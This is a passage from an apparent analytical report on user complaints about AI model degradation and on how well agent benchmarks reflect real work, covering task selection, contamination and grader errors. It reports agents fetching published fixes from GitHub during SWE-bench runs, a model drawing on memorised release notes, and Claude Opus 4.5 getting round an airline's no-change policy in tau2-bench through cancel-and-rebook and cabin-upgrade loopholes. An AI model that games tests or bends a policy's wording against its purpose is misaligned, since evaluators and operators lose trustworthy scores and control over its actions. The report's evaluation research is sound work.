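In both episodes, many users were right that something had changed but less reliable about what it was. A common theory is that companies launch a model at full strength and then quietly weaken it to save money. A user in *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes "a honeymoon phase" after each release, followed by a slow decline. Anthropic rejected this theory for Claude in its 2025 account, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the bugs alone were to blame.

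The 2026 causes were closer to what users suspected. Anthropic chose to make the model reason less by default, and the deletion bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Anthropic says it wanted to shorten waits and lower customers' usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who thought latency was "a convenient excuse" for cutting Anthropic's own costs. Outsiders cannot tell which motive drove the changes, because both would lead to the same change in the software.

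Nearly everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problems were accidental, limited and over. The best outside check is Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's summary, the audit found that Claude tended more to edit before researching, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms match the causes Anthropic published fairly well.

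The timing matches less well, because the audit dated a drop of about 67% in reasoning depth to late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. In reply, bcherny pointed out that Claude Code had recently stopped displaying the model's reasoning and that saved transcripts no longer contained it, which had probably distorted the analysis. But bcherny also mentioned adaptive thinking, a change made on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason.

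In another exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number, and Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking or address another complaint, recorded by InfoQ, that Claude Code passes work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect. The three causes it gives are probably real, but they may not explain everything users noticed.

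The 2025 account has a similar gap. It establishes that misrouting began on 5 August and that complaints began in early August, but not that the people who complained were the ones whose requests were misrouted. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, some of the early complaints would surely have come from people whose requests were handled correctly. The jump in complaints on 29 August is stronger evidence of a link, because it coincided with a change that greatly increased the number of misrouted requests.

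### Complaints about other assistants

People complain about declining assistants so often that a company would never stop investigating if it treated every wave of complaints as a sign of a fault. This makes any one wave hard to interpret. In one week of August 2026, The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected Reddit posts claiming that Perplexity had become lazy, that some providers had weakened DeepSeek, and that Claude had turned terse. The site exists to document AI's failings and would not have collected posts from satisfied users.

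OpenAI thoroughly investigated one wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Reports that Codex was performing worse had multiplied around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, although neither the company's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and they began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

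The team found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users had also changed how they used Codex. They were connecting more tools, and more of their sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Part of the perceived decline may therefore have come from users giving the same agent more demanding work.

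An investigation that finds no large fault may still have missed one. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes another problem in Codex, caused by a security measure that ran as the program started. The fault first shipped in version 0.43 on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Fitch reported it in January 2026 with a cause, a way to reproduce it and benchmarks. OpenAI's investigation had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, so it had tested releases with the fault but hadn't identified it. This is a user's account, and it doesn't show how much of the earlier dissatisfaction the fault explains.

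In September 2026, complaints about GPT-6 Astra in Codex led to a quicker admission from OpenAI. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a short Chinese news report, relays a list of fixes from Tibo, the product lead for Codex. Some skills (reusable instructions) written for earlier models were activating too often or keeping Astra from checking its own work. An experiment in managing context affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users and could make the agent stop early or answer old messages. OpenAI had also misconfigured some of the engines that run the model, and removed them after measuring lower quality in their traffic. As in Anthropic's two episodes taken together, there were faults in both the servers and the harness. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revise their old instructions, which is consistent with the reported problem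 with skills.

An assistant sometimes gets worse for a user without any fault. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a documented rule that moved some ChatGPT subscribers to a smaller model, with no notice on the screen, after they sent 160 messages to GPT-5.5 within three hours. A subscriber who felt that GPT-5.5 had become worse by the afternoon could have been noticing worse answers from the smaller model, which a benchmark of GPT-5.5 would not test.

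In the autumn of 2026, many users complained about Google's Gemini, but nobody diagnosed a fault. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll of more than 1,200 readers of the site Android Authority. Over 60% thought that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% thought it hadn't, and most of the rest were unsure. The voters chose to take part, and they were asked only whether Gemini had got worse. Three weeks earlier, Walker (2026) had noted in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* that Google had annoyed people by limiting its free and cheapest plans. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without the same poll from a period when nothing had changed. It might reflect a real fault, resentment about the limits, or the usual level of discontent among people who answer such polls.

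User complaints can detect real faults, but they also arise when nothing is wrong with the model. They are more useful when they rise suddenly, when the rise follows a known change, and when users supply something that an engineer can reproduce. They are also slow to lead to fixes. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the misrouting and 34 days to restore the default effort. Complaints also miss faults that users don't dislike. In trials, many users liked the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

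### What Anthropic promised to change

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy. The continuous tests might well have exposed the misrouting, but they would have been little help in March 2026, when the servers were working properly and the faults were in Claude Code.

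In April 2026, Anthropic made commitments specifically about Claude Code. It said that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It would give any change that might make Claude less capable a trial period and a gradual release. It also planned to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that access, Opus 4.7 had found the deletion bug in the original change, which Opus 4.6 had missed. None of these commitments specifically mentions a test that leaves a session idle for an hour, so an employee returning to an idle session may have to find the next bug of that kind.

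## Which tasks benchmarks include and leave out

Anthropic's tests did not catch Claude Code's idle-session bug because some people used the program in a way the tests did not cover. Every benchmark has similar gaps, because people ask assistants for many different things and an evaluator can test only a few hundred of them. A benchmark is therefore a sample, and its score is good evidence only about work that resembles its tasks.

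Benchmark designers can rarely pick tasks at random, the way pollsters pick people to guard against lopsided samples. They choose each task deliberately, partly because a program can grade the result and other people can repeat the test.

Suppose that an agent succeeds at work of kind k with probability pₖ. If that kind makes up a share wₖ of the benchmark and a share uₖ of what a particular user asks for, then

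benchmark score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

user's success rate = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …

Suppose one agent completes 90% of code repairs and 50% of household errands, and another completes 80% of repairs and 70% of errands. On a benchmark with two repairs for every errand, both score about 77%. Someone whose requests are four-fifths errands will see the first agent succeed 58% of the time and the second 72%. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would make the 77% more precise but no closer to what this person sees. If the benchmark contains no errands, nobody can calculate the difference from its results.

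### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

RealReplicaBench, a benchmark of online trading work, shows how much of real use a benchmark can leave out. Its makers work for Alibaba.com, a wholesale marketplace that offers merchants an agent called Accio Work. In the Chinese article *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* (August 2026), 数字生命卡兹克 describes how the team narrowed about 1.6 million complete conversations to 200,000 workflows, then to about 2,000, and finally to 107 tasks.

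A workflow is a series of steps that gets a job done, so extracting workflows probably discards conversations in which a merchant only wanted advice, changed their mind or gave up. The team then condensed the workflows to about 2,000 of high commercial value. This merges repeated jobs and would drop small chores, such as rewording a product title, even if merchants ask for them every day.

In the last cut, the team kept only the jobs that it could reproduce and whose results were clearly right or wrong, about one in 19. This would rule out haggling with a live supplier, which the team couldn't reproduce, and making a listing attractive, which has no clearly right or wrong result. Overall, the benchmark has one task for every 15,000 conversations.

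The tasks that remain are still messy. In one, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a laptop-stand project forward that day. The requirements are scattered over ten messages, and the quantity changes partway through. Twenty suppliers have sent quotes, some under several names, and four sets of different companies have similar names. The agent must find the cheapest qualified supplier, label the winning quote, flag three emails that ask for payment to a new account, draft a reply and schedule a meeting. It must also deliver a summary in JSON, which is easy for programs to read but which few purchasing managers would request.

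In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks, 65 of 107 (60.75%), and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max tied for third at 49.53%. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 demanding software changes, the leading models passed more than 70%. 数字生命卡兹克 points out that merchants usually work alongside the agent, so real jobs may go better than these unattended runs. Leaving the person out makes a task repeatable, but it also means they can't correct a mistake halfway through.

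*AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary by Alibaba.com's president, describes what is evidently the same benchmark under the name CommerceAgentBench and reports a best result of 61.7%, or one more task. Zhang was more surprised that the leading model changed with the type of work. The best model at market research and requests for quotes fell behind another on claims and listing compliance, and a third was best at publishing products and handling returns. The benchmark has 107 tasks in seven categories, or about 15 per category, so a single task typically moves a category's score by more than six points. Some of these changes in rank may therefore be due to chance, but they are also what we would expect if models have different strengths.

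### How much of human work the benchmarks cover

Online trading is a small part of what people do at work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve.

The researchers built two classifications from the database. One sorts work by field, starting with 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and dividing them into occupations and then tasks. The other sorts it into 41 activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which occur in many jobs. The benchmarks held 72,342 tasks. From each large benchmark, the researchers drew five tasks at a time until further batches added little new, which left 10,288 in total. GPT-5 then read each task and listed every field and activity it involved. On 90 tasks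 the team checked by hand, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

A benchmark's coverage is the share of a classification that at least one of its tasks touches. GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, covered 47.8% of the classification by field, and all 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5%. Every percentage for fields is a multiple of 1/23, so GDPval evidently touched 11 of the 23 job families and the whole collection touched 13. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the research, describes the 47.8% and 56.5% as shares of "work activities", but the paper's figures for activities are higher, at 58.5% for GDPval and 85.4% for all the benchmarks.

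This measure is generous, because a single task is enough to cover a job family. GAIA, which asks short factual questions, scores 47.8%, the same as GDPval. A question about enrolment in a clinical trial may count towards health care, but answering it well is little evidence that an agent could help run a clinic. However, the classification also includes physical work, so 100% is not a realistic target for software-agent benchmarks.

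Benchmarks focus heavily on computing and mathematical jobs, although these account for just 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' figures. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports 8,622 examples for these jobs, compared with 3,186 for office and administrative support, which employs more than three times as many people. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work is 70% digital, but management received only 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%.

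Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to "methodological convenience". Designers favour work that they can specify in a written instruction and verify automatically, and programming tasks meet both conditions. One reasonable defence, which the researchers partly accept, is that agents that write good software can use it to do other kinds of work. But a program that sorts a lawyer's documents does not identify which ones matter to the case.

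Measured coverage also depends heavily on who matches the benchmarks to activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found tests for only 24 of them, while the 85.4% figure implies 35. The 17 activities without tests were physical and managerial. Some of the matches are also loose. A bar exam counts as a test of developing objectives and strategies, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, counts as a test of assisting and caring for others.

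Researchers have also said that two common uses of assistants, reviewing someone's work and structuring data, lack a major benchmark, but this is no longer true of structuring data. SpreadsheetBench Verified has 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, and Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed between 87% and 89% of them. One RealReplicaBench task requires merging order records from three shopping platforms, each with its own format, into a monthly account.

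The gap in reviewing seems to have narrowed less. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 agent benchmarks and, judging by its descriptions, none mainly tests reviewing. Some individual tasks come close, such as those in *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 tasks written for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, that ask agents to find contradictions in search results or catch privacy leaks before they happen. These tasks have definite answers, but comments on a draft report are much harder to grade because two good reviewers may raise different points.

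### Incomplete requests and untidy files

Benchmark tasks can also include more of the information the agent needs than real requests on the same subject. A GAIA question specifies even how to punctuate the answer, while someone shopping for a hiking bag may not mention that they have a bad back.

In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) built 662 shopping tasks using real Amazon products and reviews. They put some of a shopper's requirements in the request and some in a stored profile, and the agent can learn others only by asking the right question. They argue that benchmarks that state every requirement at the start cannot show which one an agent missed. Such benchmarks also give no credit for a well-chosen question, so two agents can get the same score but seem quite different to a user who writes short requests.

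Deleting half of an instruction is not enough to test fairly how an agent handles incomplete requests, because several answers might then be acceptable. In Du and colleagues' method, the missing requirements exist and the agent can discover them, so the tasks remain gradable. The method does not reproduce the common situation in which shoppers work out what they want only after seeing some options.

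Few benchmarks include the many files and messages that can surround a real request. An assistant with access to someone's computer may find three versions of a budget and an email that contradicts all of them. Koc and colleagues count only five of the 27 benchmarks as starting from a large, realistic workspace, and only two of those, MyPCBench and ShellBench, set personal tasks. *LiveClawBench* (2026) warns that even a benchmark with many topics may favour tasks that are easy to isolate, build and check.

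### RealClawBench

One remedy is to base tasks on what people have already asked an agent to do. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *REALCLAWBENCH* from the logs of an organisation whose employees used OpenClaw for ordinary work, much of it involving code, files and data. They grouped 450,766 calls to the model into 110,170 sessions, of which 76,155 used tools. Removing noise and repeated attempts left 40,713. Stricter quality checks reduced this to 6,995, and the team could write an automatic grader for 5,260. They then drew up 414 candidate tasks and released 281.

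To turn a session into a task, the team rebuilt the files and software that the agent would have had at the start. It rewrote the employee's message as a standalone instruction and wrote a program to check the outcome. It rejected tasks that depended on taste or on private services it could not imitate. The resulting tasks are much easier to reproduce than the original sessions, but the filtering could have changed the mix of work.

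To test for this, Lv and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If a kind of task has share pₖ in one collection and qₖ in the other, and mₖ is the average of the two shares, then

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was below 0.05 between the released tasks and the original tool-using sessions for task type, number of user turns, number of available tools and number of tool calls.

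Under a separate classification that also fits other benchmarks, RealClawBench's distance from the original sessions was 0.146, compared with 0.283 for WildClawBench, 0.615 for SWE-bench and 1.000 for WebArena, a set of website tasks. When the team repeated the comparison with later sessions that had contributed no tasks, RealClawBench was still the closest. WildClawBench's second place suggests that people who write tasks from scratch for a product can partly match how it is used. WebArena's tasks fall outside the categories of work in these logs, which doesn't make them unrealistic.

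These checks are good evidence that the filters preserved the proportions of the work, but much weaker evidence of how people worded their requests. Lv and colleagues also scored instructions for eight signs of explicit detail, such as naming a file or stating a limit. RealClawBench's instructions averaged 6.37 of the eight, compared with 3.85 for SWE-bench and 0.95 for GAIA, and they present this as a sign of realism. But they scored the rewritten instructions, in which they had already replaced phrases that made sense only in context, so employees' own messages may have been much vaguer.

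Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 14 models, at 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. Both now have successors. As in Zhang's account, the ranking depended on the type of work. GPT-5.5 led at creating files, and MiMo V2.5 Pro, third overall, led at fixing code.

Lv and colleagues also define a score that weights the pass rate in each category by that category's share of real sessions. In the notation above, this replaces w with u for the average employee, and someone with a different mix of work could use their own shares. But weighting can't account for the jobs that the team discarded, including those that depended on style, one of the qualities that users in the vibe-testing survey found missing from benchmarks.

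### ShellBench

ShellBench, which the nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released in November 2026, focuses on everyday personal tasks. Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 requests to personal assistants from users who had agreed to share them for research. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 examples from each of the 250 largest groups. The model classified 233 groups as coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each.

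Developers then invented a workspace and a task to match a scenario. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to approve the finished task. The 100 resulting tasks reflect real use less directly than RealClawBench's, because nobody sent these exact requests. Inventing the tasks protects users' privacy and lets the developers supply complete sets of files, but they have to make up the details. Each task counts equally, however common the request behind it.

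Another influence on the selection is harder to assess. Before the final review, an automated check of difficulty and fairness used trial attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both of which appear in the results. If the check removed tasks that these two models solved easily, their scores would be lower than on an unscreened set.

An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks with a rubric, and programs grade the other ten. Among the 90, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace has 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendar exports and saved web pages. In one task, the agent must find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it has a private party that evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at a branch that is too far away.

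Accounts of the original study differ on how many models it tested. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports 13, including some from Nvidia, while *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the foundation's own announcement, names 12, none from Nvidia. The foundation's reported total of 53,100 attempts matches a count of 12. Twelve models in five harnesses make 60 pairs, of which the team left out one, and each of the remaining 59 pairs attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three effort settings.

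A December 2026 version of the paper extends the study to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The three best models were GPT-6 Astra (62.5%), Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). The lowest score was 18.8%. The average over all pairs of model and harness was 42.9%, but agents were less dependable than that average suggests, passing all three attempts in only 26.5% of cases. The choice of model usually mattered much more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the gap between the best and worst of 18 models was typically 47.9 points, while moving one model between harnesses typically changed its score by up to 8.3 points. Among the five best models, the choice of model and the choice of harness made about the same difference.

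Many agents failed because they left something out. In 77 tasks, the agent is asked which files it used, and the rubric requires the answer to name them. In the December results for the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 met every requirement except naming the files that settled the budget or the timing. The agents had been asked for those files, so failing them is fair. Still, friends who wanted dinner would have been happy with nearly all of these answers, and for them a 26% pass rate is misleadingly low.

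Rubio-Licht reports more broadly that omissions accounted for 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. If so, better search tools would help less than better checking of the final answer. But Koc and colleagues caution in the December paper that their restaurant counts cannot show which records an agent read or why it omitted one. Supporting the 87% figure would require evidence from the agents' logs.

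RealReplicaBench, RealClawBench and ShellBench all derive from real use, but their results differ on how capable a given model is. DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on all three.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealReplicaBench | Merchants' conversations with Accio Work | 107 | Pi | 49.5% |
| RealClawBench | Employees' sessions in OpenClaw | 281 | OpenClaw | 59.8% |
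| ShellBench | Scenarios based on requests to personal assistants | 100 | Pi | 21.2% |
| ShellBench | Scenarios based on requests to personal assistants | 100 | OpenClaw | 22.3% |

Differences in grading, harness version and effort must explain part of this range. Effort cannot explain most of it, since the model reached only 27.1% on ShellBench at its highest effort setting. Strict grading alone cannot explain most of it either, because RealReplicaBench also requires an agent to pass every check. A buyer can therefore infer little from the label "based on real use" about the score to expect on their own work.

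### Leaked answers and familiar formats

Contamination occurs when a model has access to a benchmark's answers, either because they were in its training data or because an agent finds them during the test. Benchmarks that draw on public material are especially vulnerable to this. The projects in SWE-bench keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can see the human fix for every task.

In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. The 71% figure doesn't measure how many passes depended on the fix, since some of the agents would presumably have solved the problem without it.

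When a program crashes because of a known fault, fetching the official fix may be the best thing an agent can do for the user. A benchmark score earned this way is misleading only as a forecast of how the agent will handle problems that nobody has solved yet, such as a fault in a company's private code. Blocking network access during the test restores the score's value as a forecast, but it also takes away a tool the agent would normally have. Even then, the model can use answers it learned in training, which OpenAI found to be a problem on SWE-bench Verified.

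Evaluators can keep tasks secret or replace them. The ShellBench team has marked 20 of its 100 tasks for public release, so outsiders will be able to examine only those 20 in full. Lv and colleagues publish their tasks and can build new ones from later logs. Their first attempt at this turned 11,638 sessions into 34 tasks, which is too few to separate agents with similar scores, because a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

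Even when a benchmark's tasks are secret, developers can train a model for its format by using many exercises of the same type, with the same file layout and style of rubric. Parsewave, which helped build ShellBench, has used the same method to make training tasks for leading AI laboratories. This doesn't show that any laboratory trained on ShellBench itself, but some models may have been trained on similar workspaces by the same maker. A user's own folders will be less similar to those workspaces than the benchmark's are.

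Gains from such practice can be real, because a model that has learned to reconcile conflicting receipts may do it well anywhere. Changing the format while keeping the work the same would test this. Research that Liu and Han cite ran a similar test by changing the harness. Models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

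### Whose requests the logs contain

Logs from one product record only the requests of that product's users. RealClawBench's sessions all came from employees of a single organisation. The team tested the benchmark against later sessions from the same OpenClaw deployment, which shows that the mix of work was stable over time but cannot show that people elsewhere ask for the same things. Lv and colleagues accept this limit and claim to represent only one group of users.

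ShellBench draws on a much larger set of requests, but they come from people who agreed to share them, and the collectors had asked these people not to disclose private information. Requests about illness, debt or divorce are probably rarer in that data than in everyday use. The team also started from the 250 largest groups of requests, which leaves out unusual ones. Together, unusual requests could make up a good part of what a person asks for in a month.

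Logs also reflect what people believe an assistant can do. A merchant whose agent twice booked the wrong freight route will probably stop asking it to book freight, so the logs will contain fewer such requests. A benchmark built from those logs would under-represent the tasks the product does badly, even if its designers sampled at random.

Labour statistics avoid this problem because they count work whether or not anyone has given it to an agent. But they cover only paid work, so O*NET leaves out activities such as choosing a restaurant with friends. Koc and colleagues cite a study in which non-work tasks made up a growing share of consumers' messages to ChatGPT.

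The objection is weakest when the people choosing a system are the same people whose sessions were logged. For the organisation behind RealClawBench, its own employees' sessions are a better guide than a broad survey of the US economy. Anyone else would need to know how their requests compare with the logged ones, but privacy constraints prevent the release of the original requests behind both RealClawBench and ShellBench.

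## What a grader counts as success

A benchmark can test exactly the kind of work a user needs and still be a poor predictor of how well an agent will do that work for them. Its grader may accept work the user would send back (a false pass) or reject work the user would have kept (a false failure).

Suppose that a user would accept a share a of an agent's results. If the grader passes a share f of the unacceptable results and fails a share m of the acceptable ones, then

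score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If the grader's error rates were the same for every agent, grading errors would usually narrow the gaps between agents without changing their order. But agents fail in different ways, some harder to detect than others, so even a grader that never fails acceptable work can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent does 60% of its tasks acceptably and the grader passes 10% of the rest, for a score of 64%. Another does only 50% acceptably, but the tests catch its mistakes less often, so the grader passes 30% of the rest and the agent scores 65%.

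### Patches that pass the tests but not review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of false passes in coding. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

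The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and decided whether to merge each one or request changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Because the code was an old version, they worked without the project's automatic checks. They were also told to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the agents.

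Reviewers differ about what is good enough, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They would have merged 68% of these. METR treats the shortfall as noise and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the benchmark's tests. The share that maintainers would have merged was 34.9 points lower, or 24.2 points lower after adjusting for noise (standard error 2.7). Even with that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The adjusted scores were still about half the automated grader's when a patch only had to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to final details don't explain the whole gap.

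The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons revealed differences between models with similar test scores. Of the 95 issues, Claude Opus 4 passed 60, GPT-5 passed 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Claude models, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. With about 60 reviewed patches per model, the size of these differences is uncertain, but developers would notice differences of this kind, which test suites don't detect.

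The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises after review, so the study doesn't compare AI with people on equal terms. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and models released since Sonnet 4.5 may do better. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but that evidence disappeared when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

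Maintainers are also demanding users, because they have to look after the code for years. Someone who needs a script to stop crashing before a meeting might be happy with a clumsy fix.

### Tests that reject working code

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

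In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. One of these problems is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails, because the import fails before any test runs.

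In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, one task came from a SymPy change that fixed three separate faults in one function, but the description mentioned only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 problems. If no model could pass them without prior knowledge of the hidden requirements, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score could just mean that a model had memorized more. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included information from later release notes about a parameter that the tests required.

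SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, had similar problems. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human oversight flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, flagged 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

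Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro produce false passes. The engineers found that tests for 9.4% of tasks covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 that the engineers judged broken. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may be solutions that happened to use the names a strict test required.

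These audits seem to conflict with a check by METR, but the samples and standards differ. In METR's check, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's maintainers also turned down most of the patches that passed, so they would turn down many failed patches that fixed the issue clumsily. Neither study estimates both error rates on the same representative sample, so nobody can say which error is more common in coding benchmarks overall.

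Evaluators can catch some of these faults before release. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable. It also warns that a 0% pass rate over many attempts probably means the task is broken. For coding agents, it suggests using a rubric to grade code quality alongside the tests, which could reveal some of the defects that maintainers objected to.

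### Doing nothing, and finding a way round

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, checks the final state of a database. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database.

An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o, which talked to customers and looked up their bookings, passed 35%. When a flight can't be changed, a customer who receives no reply has much worse service than one who hears a clear explanation, but both conversations earn full marks.

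Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark should meet two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. The silent agent's success violated this requirement, because it knew nothing about ticketing rules. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. A benchmark lacks it when weak tests accept a wrong patch. The researchers found flaws of each kind in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

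Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find such faults, and some newer benchmarks report the result. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that gives one uninformative reply and calls no tools passes none of 397 tasks. This result doesn't rule out false passes for an agent that does half the work.

Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, that led to what a passenger would consider a false failure. The benchmark's airline does not let passengers modify basic economy tickets, and the grader counts a refusal as the correct response. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's tests, the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, and sometimes upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, whose tickets can be changed, then changed the flight. Its reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" in a case where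 the simulated customer needed to travel after a death in the family.

For the airline, the grader was right to fail these workarounds, because the model had obeyed the policy's wording but defeated its purpose. When the policy included its aim, which was to prevent any route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models. A developer has an interest in explaining away its own model's lost points, but the score does depend on whether the customer or the company counts as the user.

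### Success criteria without a fixed answer

A task that changes a database can have one correct final state, but a request for a hiking bag has many good answers. EverydayBench, released in November 2026, therefore grades results against a list of criteria instead of a single correct answer. Huang and colleagues wrote 77 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel, careers and research, which agents carry out on the live web. Each task has an average of 7.6 criteria, and at least three people agree on them. The criteria include needs that the user doesn't state. For example, a good answer for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would cover preparing for the cold.

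One task asks the agent to search public listings and recommend one to three studio flats. Suppose the user can pay at most $1,400 a month, and an agent recommends a studio at $1,500 with one month free on a year's lease.

A program checks what it can from the agent's submission alone. For example, eleven payments of $1,500 average $1,375 a month over twelve months, so if the agent reports $1,375, its arithmetic is right and the studio is within the limit. The program also recalculates the cash needed to move in.

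The program cannot check whether the rent is $1,500, so a language model compares the agent's claims about rent and availability with the listing page the agent cited. If the page gives $1,550, the claim fails, and the true average of about $1,421 is over the limit. If the page doesn't load, the claim counts as unverified rather than false.

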